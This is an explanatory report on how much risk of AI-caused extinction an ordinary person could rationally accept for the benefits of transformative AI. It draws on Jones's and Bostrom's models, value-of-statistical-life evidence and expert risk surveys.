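# How much risk of AI catastrophe ordinary people would accept for the benefits of transformative AI

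## The question and the quantities needed to answer it

Transformative AI is AI that can speed up economic growth and science at least as much as the industrial revolution did. It may lead to superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental work. Such systems could make people many times richer and cure most of the diseases that now kill them, but they could also kill everyone. Economists and philosophers have begun to ask how likely extinction would have to be before an ordinary person should prefer to do without the technology.

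Suppose that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year if nothing goes wrong, but carries a small one-time chance of killing everyone. Should we develop it if that chance is 1%, or 10%? The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) calls this the Oppenheimer question, after the physicist who led the development of the first atomic bomb. At that growth rate, incomes rise more than 50-fold in 40 years, according to *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article on Jones's work from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. American income per person doubled over the past 40 years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) poses the same choice in years of life instead of income.

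### The break-even risk

Let V0 be the value a person places on the rest of their life without the AI, and V1 the value they place on it if the AI succeeds. A catastrophe, in the calculations that follow, is an event caused by AI that kills everyone, so it leaves the person with nothing. If its probability is p, then having the AI is worth (1 − p) × V1 on average, and never having it is worth V0. The break-even risk is the probability at which the two are equal:

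p* = 1 − V0/V1

At any lower risk the person does better with the AI, and at any higher risk without it.

Someone with 40 years left to live who cares only about the number of years has a break-even risk of 1 − 40/50, or 20%, if a successful AI would add ten years. If it would double the 40 years, the break-even risk is 50%. Bostrom supposes that medicine after superintelligence could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years of life. The break-even risk is then 97%.

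The answer therefore depends first on what people expect AI to deliver, and forecasters expect less than either Jones or Bostrom assumes. In a June and July 2026 survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert put American life expectancy in 2100 at 95 years if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. The median expert also expected advanced economies to grow 5% a year in 2050 under rapid progress, compared with about 2% recently, and gave only a one-in-ten chance of growth as fast as the 10% in Jones's question.

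### "This AI or never" and "now or a year later"

The formula above compares having the AI with never having it. Most real decisions are about whether to launch a system now or wait while researchers make it safer. For these decisions, the useful quantity is the risk reduction per year of delay, which is how many percentage points of catastrophe risk a year's wait must remove to be worthwhile.

The main drawback of waiting is that a person might die during the delay, from causes other than an AI catastrophe, and miss whatever the AI would have brought. The mortality rate is the chance of such a death in a given year. Suppose that this rate is 0.3% for the person with 40 years left, that success would bring Bostrom's 1,400 years, and that the risk of catastrophe today is 10%. Launching now gives 0.9 × 1,400 = 1,260 expected years. Waiting a year gives one more ordinary year and then, with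 probability 99.7%, the same gamble at a lower risk. The two options are equal if the risk has fallen to 9.8%, so waiting a year is better if it reduces the risk by more than 0.2 percentage points.

So the same person would accept a 97% risk if the alternative were never getting the AI, yet refuse a 10% risk if another year of safety work would lower it to 9%. These choices are consistent because refusing the AI forever means losing 1,360 years of expected life, while waiting a year means losing them only if the person dies during that year, which is unlikely.

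Age matters far more to the second question than to the first. Someone with nine years left and a 6% chance of dying this year has a break-even risk of 99%, close to the younger person's 97%. But for a year's delay to be worthwhile for them, it would have to remove 5.7 percentage points of risk, nearly thirty times as much as for the younger person. A high break-even risk is therefore not an argument against a pause (a deliberate halt or slowdown, by law or agreement, in the development of the most advanced AI), unless the pause would last so long that people alive today would never see transformative AI. Nobody has measured how much a year's delay would reduce the risk.

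### How people value money, time and other lives

Years of life are a crude measure of what people want. A better measure uses evidence on how they trade safety against other goods. Economists usually start with the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the money people trade for a small change in their chance of dying, divided by that change. In an article by Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026), Jones gives the standard example of a $10 million VSL, the value American government agencies generally use. It implies that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than the country's yearly output per person, about $86,000. Researchers infer such values mostly from people's choices about jobs and products.

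The value of a statistical life (VSL) lets us measure AI's benefits and dangers in the same unit. If a person values their remaining life at $10 million and a successful AI would bring them another $1 million in benefits, their break-even risk is 1 − 10/11, or about 9%. This figure is probably too high, because the VSL is a price for small risks. A person who would accept a 1% chance of death for $100,000 may want much more than ten times that for a 10% chance, since they would be less likely to live to spend the money.

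People also give less weight to a benefit the later it comes. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which that weight falls, and the part due to delay alone is called pure time preference. The mortality rate already covers the chance of dying before enjoying the benefit, so including that chance here would count it twice. Discounting greatly reduces the value of very long lives. At 3% a year, a year of life three decades away counts for about two-fifths of a year now, and even an endless life is worth only about 33 present years. If each person's chance of dying stays constant from year to year, as Bostrom assumes, a 3% rate cuts his 1,400 years to the equivalent of 33 and the ordinary 40 years to 18, which lowers the break-even risk from 97% to 44%.

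Risk aversion further lowers the risk people would accept. Economists measure it with a number, gamma, that describes how fast extra consumption or extra years of life lose value as a person has more of them. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much if gamma is 1, and a quarter as much if gamma is 2. Once gamma exceeds 1, there is a ceiling on how much good any amount of wealth can do. Gamma affects Jones's answer more than anything else in his simplest model. With a gamma of 1, Jones finds that people should accept up to a 33% risk of extinction in exchange for 10% growth. With a gamma of 2 or 3, the limit drops to 2% or less.

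Gamma can differ between years of life and money. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, though someone who valued every year equally would be indifferent. For years of life he uses a gamma of 0.26, which he describes as typical of findings in health economics. With that gamma, the break-even risk for an AI that turns 40 certain years into 80 is 40%, compared with 50% if every year were valued equally. An ordinary person might therefore accept a larger risk for a longer life than for a larger income. SIEPR's article reports a similar result from one version of Jones's model, in which halving mortality raises the acceptable risk from 4% to 25% or more.

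The answer also depends on whose lives count. Counting one's contemporaries does not change the break-even risk if their prospects are similar to those of the person deciding. They too stand to gain from a successful AI and to die in a catastrophe, so V0 and V1 grow in the same proportion. Counting people not yet born can change the break-even risk. Bostrom's calculations use a person-affecting view, on which only the interests of people who exist, or will exist anyway, count. Longtermism holds that effects on the very long-run future, including effects on people not yet born, matter most or nearly most.

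The AI that raises a person's remaining life from 40 years to 80 has a break-even risk of 50% if the person counts only their own life. If they also value future generations as much as a million years of their own life, the break-even risk falls to 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. This adds the million years to both V0 and V1, on the assumption that those generations will live whether or not anyone builds the AI and that only a catastrophe would prevent them. The break-even risk would be higher if AI also made the long-run future better or more secure, and longtermists disagree about how much it would.

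### What it means to accept a risk rationally

In this report, a person could rationally accept a given risk if accepting it is consistent with their other choices about how much to pay for safety, how to weigh the present against the future, and what to give up for others. This definition does not predict what they would say if asked.

People need not treat a 10% risk from AI as they treat a 10% risk from anything else, because the benefits may differ. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a news analysis from September 2026, points out that almost nobody would tolerate such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. But a flight offers very little compared with the rest of one's life. A traveller who values a trip at $1,000 more than it costs, and her life at $10 million, should accept a risk of death of up to about 1 in 10,000. She could consistently refuse a 10% risk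 from the plane and accept it from AI if she expected enormous benefits from AI. If she expected only a modest rise in income, she should refuse both.

A break-even risk does not entitle anyone to impose that risk on others. A developer who launches a superintelligence risks everyone's life, including the lives of people who would have refused, unlike a patient who chooses a dangerous operation for themselves. People also have good reasons for having different thresholds. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are comfortable and secure. Jones, in SIEPR's article, raises the possibility that the entrepreneurs who design AI tolerate more risk than the average person. An average threshold does not show these differences. Even if every living adult would accept the gamble, that would not settle who may decide on their behalf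 or what they owe to children and the unborn.

### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

The break-even risk must be compared with the actual probability of catastrophe. No one can calculate this probability from past cases, so the available figures are all judgments, and they often cover outcomes other than the death of everyone.

The best-known come from a survey made in 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question concerned the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to what philosophers call existential risk: the risk of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Opinion was so divided that the middle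 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, as Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, notes. (Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, whose median was 10%, but thinks they probably echo what humans have written.)

Some researchers objected to the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main American association, complained that the questions took the perspective of people already worried about extinction. He also doubted that most respondents had done a careful risk analysis, and that doubt is hard to dispute. There is better evidence against the suspicion that worried researchers were overrepresented. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, reports in its *FAQ* that respondents who had given the subject little or no thought had the same median,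 5%.

More recent forecasts separate the risk by how far AI advances. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts that chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, where AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures are 5% and 10%. The rapid scenario is the relevant one because the break-even question assumes that someone builds transformative AI. An event that kills a tenth of humanity need not kill the rest, so these experts' figures for extinction can be no higher.

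People who lead AI laboratories, or once worked in them, tend to name higher numbers. Evan Hubinger, who heads a team at the AI company Anthropic that works on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, said in September 2026 that the odds of human extinction within a decade are over 10%, according to Axios. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in 2025 that there is a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a broader category than extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, has said 10% to 20%, though he also says that anybody who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, thinks an AI doomsday much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

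Even if these figures are guesses, most lie between 1% and 25%, the range in which the answer depends on a person's preferences. Someone with a gamma of 1 in Jones's model would accept a risk of up to 33%, and so would go ahead at any of these figures. Someone with a gamma of 2 or 3 would accept 2% at most, and so would refuse at nearly all of them.

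## What people pay to avoid small risks of death

### How economists measure the VSL

The "statistical life" in the VSL is one fewer death, on average, in a large group. In an example from the US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Mortality Risk Valuation*, 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death, but nobody has said what they would pay to avoid certain death.

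Most of the evidence comes from wages. If two jobs need the same skills but one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death and pays $1,000 more a year, the workers who take it are accepting a rate of $10 million per statistical life. Researchers use statistics on large numbers of workers to separate the pay for danger from the pay for education, experience and unpleasant conditions. Of the 26 studies behind EPA's recommended value, 21 used wages. Workers make these choices with real money at stake, but they may misjudge the danger. People who mind danger least are also the most likely to take dangerous jobs, so their extra pay may be less than other people would demand.

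Purchases of safety equipment, such as smoke detectors and optional safety features on cars, are a second source. Someone who pays $50 to cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000 values safety at $5 million or more per death avoided, and perhaps much more, since they might have bought the device at twice the price. Surveys, the third source, can cover people without jobs and risks that no product reduces. But respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state, and many people struggle to tell a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 100,000.

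### The values that American agencies use

The $10 million in Jones's example is now somewhat low. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated) puts the VSL at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses $14.1 million for 2026 (Kearsley 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). EPA's $7.4 million, in 2006 dollars, is nearly $12 million at today's prices.

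Estimates vary widely around these single figures. HHS also gives a low value of $6.6 million and a high one of $21.5 million. The latest review by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, covered 277 studies from 49 countries, according to Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*. But even a large number of studies does not remove publication bias. A negative VSL makes no sense, so a researcher who finds one will probably suspect the data and may never publish it, while an estimate that is too high by the same amount looks plausible and gets published. This pushes the average of published estimates above the true value, so a VSL well below the official figures is a serious possibility.

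On January 12, 2026, EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, two common air pollutants, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). EPA argued that its earlier figures had given the public a false sense of precision. Resources for the Future, a research institute, replies that EPA had long published ranges as well as best estimates, and that the agency still gives money figures for the costs of its rules, which are also uncertain. EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, said the agency would still consider lives saved, ABC News (2026) reported. EPA's stated doubts are mainly about how much harm the pollution does, so they are not evidence that people value their safety less than economists thought.

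The other change concerned age. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that valued a child's life at twice an adult's. It withdrew the guidance in a Federal Register notice (2026), partly because the evidence came from only a handful of surveys, including some of parents in Milan and Orlando. American agencies now generally apply one VSL to everyone, partly for political reasons. In 2003 EPA caused an outcry by using a "senior discount" for people over 65, and agencies have avoided such discounts since.

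Age matters more if people are paying for years of life. HHS divides its VSL by the remaining life expectancy of a 40-year-old, which is 23.1 years after discounting at 3% a year, and gets $611,000 per year of life. On that basis, a person with only ten discounted years left would have a VSL of about $6 million. But an older person may have more savings and fewer other uses for them, so the VSL need not fall in proportion to the years remaining.

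Richer people pay more for safety. HHS assumes that the VSL rises in proportion to income. Consistent with this, Chevalier (2025) notes in *Existential AI risk* that income per person and VSL estimates are both about half as large in Europe as in the United States. Given the American VSL of $14 million, we would expect a VSL of about $1.4 million in a country with a tenth of the income. The break-even risk need not change, because it depends on how the value of life compares with the value of extra income, and that ratio is the same in both countries if the VSL is proportional to income.

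### What AI safety would be worth at these prices

Jones's growth model concerns whether to build the AI at all. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), a companion paper, assumes that someone will build it and uses the value of a statistical life (VSL) to estimate how much people should pay to make it safer.

The paper begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response, mostly by working, shopping and travelling less. Many experts put the risk from AI at least as high as 0.3%, so a similar sacrifice might seem reasonable. At a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, removing a 0.3% risk of death is worth $30,000 per person, while 4% of GDP is only about $3,400 per person.

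The comparison is weaker than it looks because the 0.3% does not measure how much risk the lost output removed. Covid killed 1.3 million Americans, nearly 0.4% of the population, even with the precautions. If the precautions prevented deaths equal to a further 0.3% of the population, Americans paid about $1.1 million per life saved, far below the value of a statistical life. If they prevented a tenth as many deaths, Americans paid over $11 million per life. Jones concedes that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount of output to give up, and builds a model instead.

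In the model a person has income y and spends x of it on safety. At the end of a first period, which lasts ten years in the baseline, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. If V is the discounted value of life after that date, the person chooses x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × V

where u is the utility, or wellbeing, from consumption. The best choice is the point at which one more dollar of safety costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in a better chance of survival. The person is selfish, and V includes nothing for future generations.

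Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction, at most half of which can be removed by spending on safety. Spending an entire year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million, or about 180 times yearly consumption per person, and gamma is 2. Under these assumptions, optimal safety spending is 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years. Halving either the initial risk or the VSL lowers the baseline figure to 8.3%, while assuming that people also care about a future population the size of today's raises it to 29.5%.

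Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations varying them. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the VSL from $5 million to $15 million, and the effectiveness of spending from zero to almost perfect. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In 33% of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or because money did little to reduce it. In the baseline, it would also be zero if the initial risk were 0.1% or if safety measures worked only a fifth as well.

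However, these results are hard to reconcile with the VSL they are based on. Jones uses yearly consumption of $56,000 per person, so giving up 15.8% of it for ten years costs about $88,000. This lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth only about $33,000 at a VSL of $10 million.

The mismatch arises because the model compares the benefit of ten years of spending with the loss of only one year's consumption. If we count the cost in all ten years, the best level of spending is zero in the baseline, where the initial risk is 1%. It would be 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk were 5%, and 15.8% if it were 10%. The simulations use the same equation, so their average is also too high for risks of 0% to 2%.

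Smaller programmes are easier to defend. In slides from August 2025, Jones says spending $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of American GDP, is "straightforward to justify". Over ten years that would cost each American about $2,900, which is worthwhile at a VSL of $10 million if it lowers the risk by 0.03 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.97%. The spending would have to be two to three times as effective as in Jones's baseline. That is quite possible, because the most promising projects would probably be funded first, but nobody has measured the effect of safety spending.

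Growiec and Prettner (2025) use a related approach in *The Economics of p(doom)* and also find that a rational person would devote very large resources to reducing the risk, and in some cases would prefer not to develop transformative AI at all.

### Do people value preventing extinction this highly?

Chevalier accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk from AI, but doubts that the value of a statistical life (VSL) shows how much people are willing to pay to reduce it. Jones has to assume that the cost of human extinction equals the sum of the costs of the individual deaths. Chevalier tests this assumption on asteroids, which can also kill everyone.

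Serious American efforts to deflect asteroids began in 2015, and in 2022 a NASA spacecraft changed the path of a harmless one. Chevalier puts the cost at $3 billion, a generous estimate, and guesses that the programme halved the danger. Over ten years, this would reduce the chance of an impact that devastates the United States by about 1.2 in 100,000. With 340 million Americans, the programme would save about 4,000 lives in expectation, at roughly $0.75 million each. That is a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would suggest for lives ten years from now.

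Chevalier offers two explanations. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the deaths, or they may care a great deal but find such small probabilities hard to judge. The second explanation fits the polls better, since only 9% of American adults in 2023 thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Governments also have a reason to spend less than their citizens would like, because every country benefits from a deflected asteroid whether or not it has paid. The same incentive to let others pay applies to AI.

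The $0.75 million is also a weak guide to what people would be willing to pay. It is the average price of the safety NASA bought, and a buyer might have been willing to pay much more. The figure would show how much the public values safety only if NASA could have bought more at the same price and chose not to.

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, points out in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that most proposals for reducing the danger would also affect how fast AI develops, so it is difficult to separate spending on safety from giving up some of AI's benefits. Gans goes further, arguing that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI down dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI's economic value is too high. If he is right, safety would mostly require people to wait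 longer for income and medical progress from AI, and a research budget leaves out most of that loss.

Lashkari also asks whether people treat unknown probabilities like known ones. Many people dislike gambles with unknown odds, and may want to plan for the worst plausible figure. A worker considering a dangerous trade can look up its accident record, but superintelligence has no such record. A VSL estimated from wages would therefore understate what someone who dislikes unknown odds would pay to reduce a risk that might be anywhere from 1% to 10%.

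### Why the VSL cannot price a large risk

All the evidence behind the VSL concerns small risks. EPA's rules typically change a person's yearly chance of dying by 1 in 1,000 at most, but most expert estimates of the risk from AI are 10 to 250 times as large. Applying the VSL to AI therefore means extrapolating beyond the evidence. For example, multiplying a VSL of $10 million by the risk would value a 10% risk at $1 million and a 50% risk at $5 million.

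A 40-year-old woman who spends $56,000 a year has roughly $1.25 million to spend over the rest of her life, based on the 23 discounted years that HHS assigns to someone her age. She therefore cannot pay $5 million to avoid a 50% risk of death. But there is no limit to what she may demand for accepting a risk, and past some level of risk there may be no sum that she would accept.

To find the right amounts we need a utility function, which says how good her life is at each level of wealth. Let w be her wealth as a multiple of what she has now, and let death have a utility of zero. Two possible functions are:

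- with gamma at 1, u(w) = 8 + ln w
- with gamma at 2, u(w) = 9 − 1/w

Both functions give her a utility of 8 today. For tiny risks, the VSL is her utility divided by the utility of one more dollar. Under both functions, this makes the VSL eight times her wealth, or $10 million, so a researcher who studies wages couldn't tell the functions apart. To accept a risk p, she needs enough money to bring her wealth w to the point where (1 − p) × u(w) = 8. To remove the same risk, she would pay up to the point where u(w) = (1 − p) × 8.

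| Risk of death | VSL × risk | Most she would pay to avoid it (gamma 2) | Least she would accept to take it (gamma 2) | Least she would accept to take it (gamma 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $9,920 | $10,090 | $10,050 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $93,000 | $110,000 | $105,000 |
| 10% | $1 million | $560,000 | $10 million | $1.8 million |
| 50% | $5 million | $1 million | no sum is enough | $3.7 billion |

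Multiplying works well up to a risk of about 1%. At 10% it gives nearly twice what she would pay to avoid the risk and, if gamma is 2, only a tenth of what she would demand to accept it. At 50% it is useless for estimating either amount. With a gamma of 2, her utility can never exceed 9, however rich she becomes, so she will not accept a risk above about 11% (1 − 8/9) for money alone. She could still accept a higher risk in exchange for a longer life, which adds to her utility in another way.

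The question for transformative AI is what benefits would make the danger worth accepting, so what she would demand to accept the risk matters more than what she would pay to avoid it. If AI would bring her another $1 million, the utility functions give a break-even risk of 7% when gamma is 1 and 5% when it is 2, compared with 9% from simply adding the money to the VSL. For larger benefits, the break-even risk depends much more on gamma, which the VSL alone cannot determine.

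The way the VSL changes with income gives some evidence about gamma. If the woman's wealth doubled, her VSL would become 2.2 times as large with a gamma of 1, and more than four times as large with a gamma of 2. HHS assumes that it would only double. Lashkari puts the rise in the VSL at 0.5% to 1% for each 1% rise in income, and infers a gamma of about 0.3 to 0.8. That is well below the 2 that Jones uses for safety spending, and would make people more willing to gamble on great wealth. But the evidence comes from the incomes people have today. Someone's gamma could be below 1 over that range and much higher at 50 times the income, where they would already have nearly everything money can buy.

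## Charles Jones's model of economic growth against extinction risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how much extinction risk people should accept for faster growth. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the final version, *The AI Dilemma*, in 2024. Jones built one model of when to switch off a dangerous AI and another of whether to take a one-time gamble on it. If AI raises growth to 10% but does not lengthen lives, his break-even risk is about 2% with a gamma of 3 and 35% with a gamma close to 1.

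### When to switch the AI off

Suppose that society can run an AI that makes the economy grow at a yearly rate g, but that adds a probability δ of extinction for every year of use. The only choice is how many years, T, to run it. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. Either everyone dies immediately, or consumption jumps to c = e^(gT) times today's level and stays there for ever. The chance of survival is e^(−δT), so expected welfare is proportional to

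e^(−δT) × u(c)

where u(c) is the utility of a year at consumption c, and death has a utility of zero. The size of the population and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so they do not affect the best choice of T.

One more year of AI brings a chance δ of losing everything, which costs δ × u(c). It also raises consumption by a fraction g, which adds g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. Society should keep the AI running while the gain exceeds the cost, and stop when

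u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side, which Jones calls v(c), is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. He spreads a VSL of $10 million over 40 years to get about $250,000 for a year of life. He puts consumption per person at about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption in the United States today. If the AI brings 10% growth at a yearly risk of 1%, the right side is 10, and society should run the AI until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

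How rich that is depends on gamma. In the table, c is a multiple of today's consumption, and each formula for v gives 6 when c is 1.

| Gamma | Value of a year of life, v(c) | Consumption at which v = 10 | Years of AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

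With a gamma of 1, the value of life rises so slowly that society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. By comparison, American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. With a gamma of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer.

The 33% is the total risk at the best stopping point, which is lower than the break-even risk. Someone with a gamma of 1 choosing between 55 times her current consumption and what she has now would compare utilities of 10 and 6, so she would accept a risk of up to 40%.

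The result also depends heavily on the assumed yearly risk. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so nobody should switch the AI on at any of the three gammas. Even at 1.5%, a society with a gamma of 1 should run the AI for less than seven years and accept a total risk of about 10%. Jones describes the yearly risks of 1% and 2% as "completely made up".

The value of a year of life matters just as much. HHS puts it at $611,000, allowing for discounting, which is about 11 times the $56,000 of yearly consumption that Jones uses in his paper on safety spending. At that ratio, society should never switch on an AI that brings 10% growth at a yearly risk of 1%, even with a gamma of 1.

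### Why unlimited wealth is worth so little

When gamma is above 1, utility has a ceiling. With a gamma of 2, the utility function that matches American data is u(c) = 7 − 1/c. Today's consumption gives a utility of 6, twice as much gives 6.5, ten times as much gives 6.9, and infinite consumption gives 7. Because people today already have six-sevenths of the maximum utility, they should not accept more than a one-in-seven chance of dying, however much AI would raise their consumption.

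Jones's model of a one-time gamble is more realistic because it lets the economy grow without AI. If society uses AI, everyone dies at once with some probability, and otherwise growth is permanently faster. If society refuses, consumption grows by 2% a year. Mortality is 1% a year, and the discount rate apart from mortality is also 1%, so the weight on future utility falls by r = 2% a year.

In the model, a planner decides by adding up the utility of everyone alive at each date, including people born later. The 1% is what remains of the planner's time preference after subtracting the birth rate. A selfish person with a pure time preference of 1% would reach the same answers, because her chance of being alive also falls by 1% a year. The results therefore apply to an ordinary citizen who cares about nobody else.

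The most extreme benefit Jones considers is a singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite at once. If the AI does not also lengthen lives, and gamma is above 1, the break-even risk is

p* = 1 / (1 + (γ − 1) × v) × 1 / (1 + (γ − 1) × g0/r)

where γ is gamma, v is today's value of a year of life and g0 is the growth rate without AI. For a gamma of 2, this is 1/7 × 1/2, or 7.1%. For a gamma of 3, it is 1/13 × 1/3, or 2.6%. The first fraction is how far people are below the ceiling today, as a share of the ceiling. The second is the share of that gap, over the whole discounted future, that ordinary growth would leave open. With a gamma of 2, growth at 2% a year would close half of the gap without any AI.

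Since infinite consumption is worth so little, fast growth is worth nearly as much. An AI that brings 10% growth has a break-even risk of 4.9% with a gamma of 2 and 1.9% with a gamma of 3. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expects 5% growth under rapid AI progress, which lowers the break-even risks to 3.2% and 1.3%.

The ceiling disappears when gamma is 1 or less. Infinite consumption then brings infinite utility, and people should accept any risk short of certain death. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing and notes that a large economic literature focuses on gammas above 1. That is a reasonable ground for doubting the utility function at extreme wealth, but it is not a measurement of gamma. Lashkari's estimates of 0.3 to 0.8 are in the range with no ceiling.

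The ceiling could also rise. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, which summarises and extends Jones's work, relays the economist Philip Trammell's point that someone with infinite wealth today could live better than someone with infinite wealth a thousand years ago, because today's medicines, foods and electronics did not exist then. An AI that invents new kinds of goods may therefore improve the best possible life as well as bringing people closer to it. If the ceiling rose from 7 to 8 with a gamma of 2, the break-even risk for a singularity would go from 7% to 19%.

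### What longer lives add

An AI that can raise growth to 10% would probably also find treatments for cancer and heart disease. Jones therefore repeats the calculation for an AI that halves mortality, from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
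|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For someone close to the ceiling, the value of the future is roughly the ceiling divided by r. Halving mortality lowers r from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future a third more valuable, so a 25% risk of losing it cancels the gain. Faster growth adds only a few percentage points to this break-even risk. If the AI halved mortality and left growth at 2%, the break-even risk would still be 26% with a gamma of 2 and 25% with a gamma of 3. Using 11 instead of 6 for the value of a year of life lowers the 29% break-even risk only to 27%.

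Jones (2025) explains the intuition in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, his slides for a talk at the International Monetary Fund: "We do not need a 4th flat screen TV or a 3rd iphone." People who are already comfortable need more years to enjoy what they have.

Jones also says that mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". If an AI creates a yearly extinction risk of δ and ordinary mortality is m, a person's chance of surviving T years is e^(−(δ + m)T), so her survival depends only on their sum. An AI that added 0.4 percentage points of yearly extinction risk but cut ordinary mortality by 0.5 points would make her safer. The utility of extra money, by contrast, depends on gamma.

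The comparison is sound for someone who cares only about her own survival, but weaker for someone who also cares about her descendants. In a separate paper on extinction risk as a source of impatience, Growiec and Prettner (2025) point out that having children can partly or fully hedge against a person's own death, but not against extinction. Jones notes that many people think a 10% chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and that this would lower the acceptable risk.

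Three of the model's assumptions affect the 29% strongly:

- **Remaining life.** With a constant mortality rate of 1%, everyone has 100 years left on average, whatever their age. If a person has 40 years left and the AI doubles them to 80, the same calculation gives a break-even risk of 40%.
- **The discount rate.** With a pure time preference of 3% instead of 1%, the 29% falls to 18%, since most of the extra years are far away.
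- **The size of the benefit.** An AI that brought only the gains in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, raising life expectancy from 85 years to 95 and growth from 2% to 5%, would have a break-even risk of 9% with a gamma of 2, even if both improvements arrived at once.

A gamma of 1.5, which many economists consider realistic, falls between Jones's cases. At that value, the break-even risk is 10% for an AI that brings 10% growth, and 34% if the AI also halves mortality.

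### Caring more about the future can raise the acceptable risk

If AI brings only wealth, a planner who gives more weight to future generations accepts less risk. As r approaches zero, the value of the future that extinction would destroy grows without limit, but the ceiling still caps what wealth can add to it, so the break-even risk falls to zero.

If AI also reduces mortality, the opposite happens. Jones lowers the discount rate apart from mortality from 1% to −0.45%, and finds the following break-even risks for a singularity:

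| Gamma | Mortality unchanged, 1% rate | Mortality unchanged, −0.45% rate | Mortality halved, 1% rate | Mortality halved, −0.45% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93% | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 3.1% | 30% | 91% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 27% | 91% |

The rate can be negative because it is the planner's time preference minus the birth rate. If the planner has no time preference, a rate of −0.45% means that births add 0.45% to the population each year while deaths remove 1%. Without AI, the population shrinks by 0.55% a year and halves every 126 years. If AI halves mortality, it shrinks by only 0.05% a year. Total future years of life per person now alive are about 180 without AI and 2,000 with halved mortality, so a planner who adds up years of life should accept a 91% risk of extinction in exchange for halving mortality.

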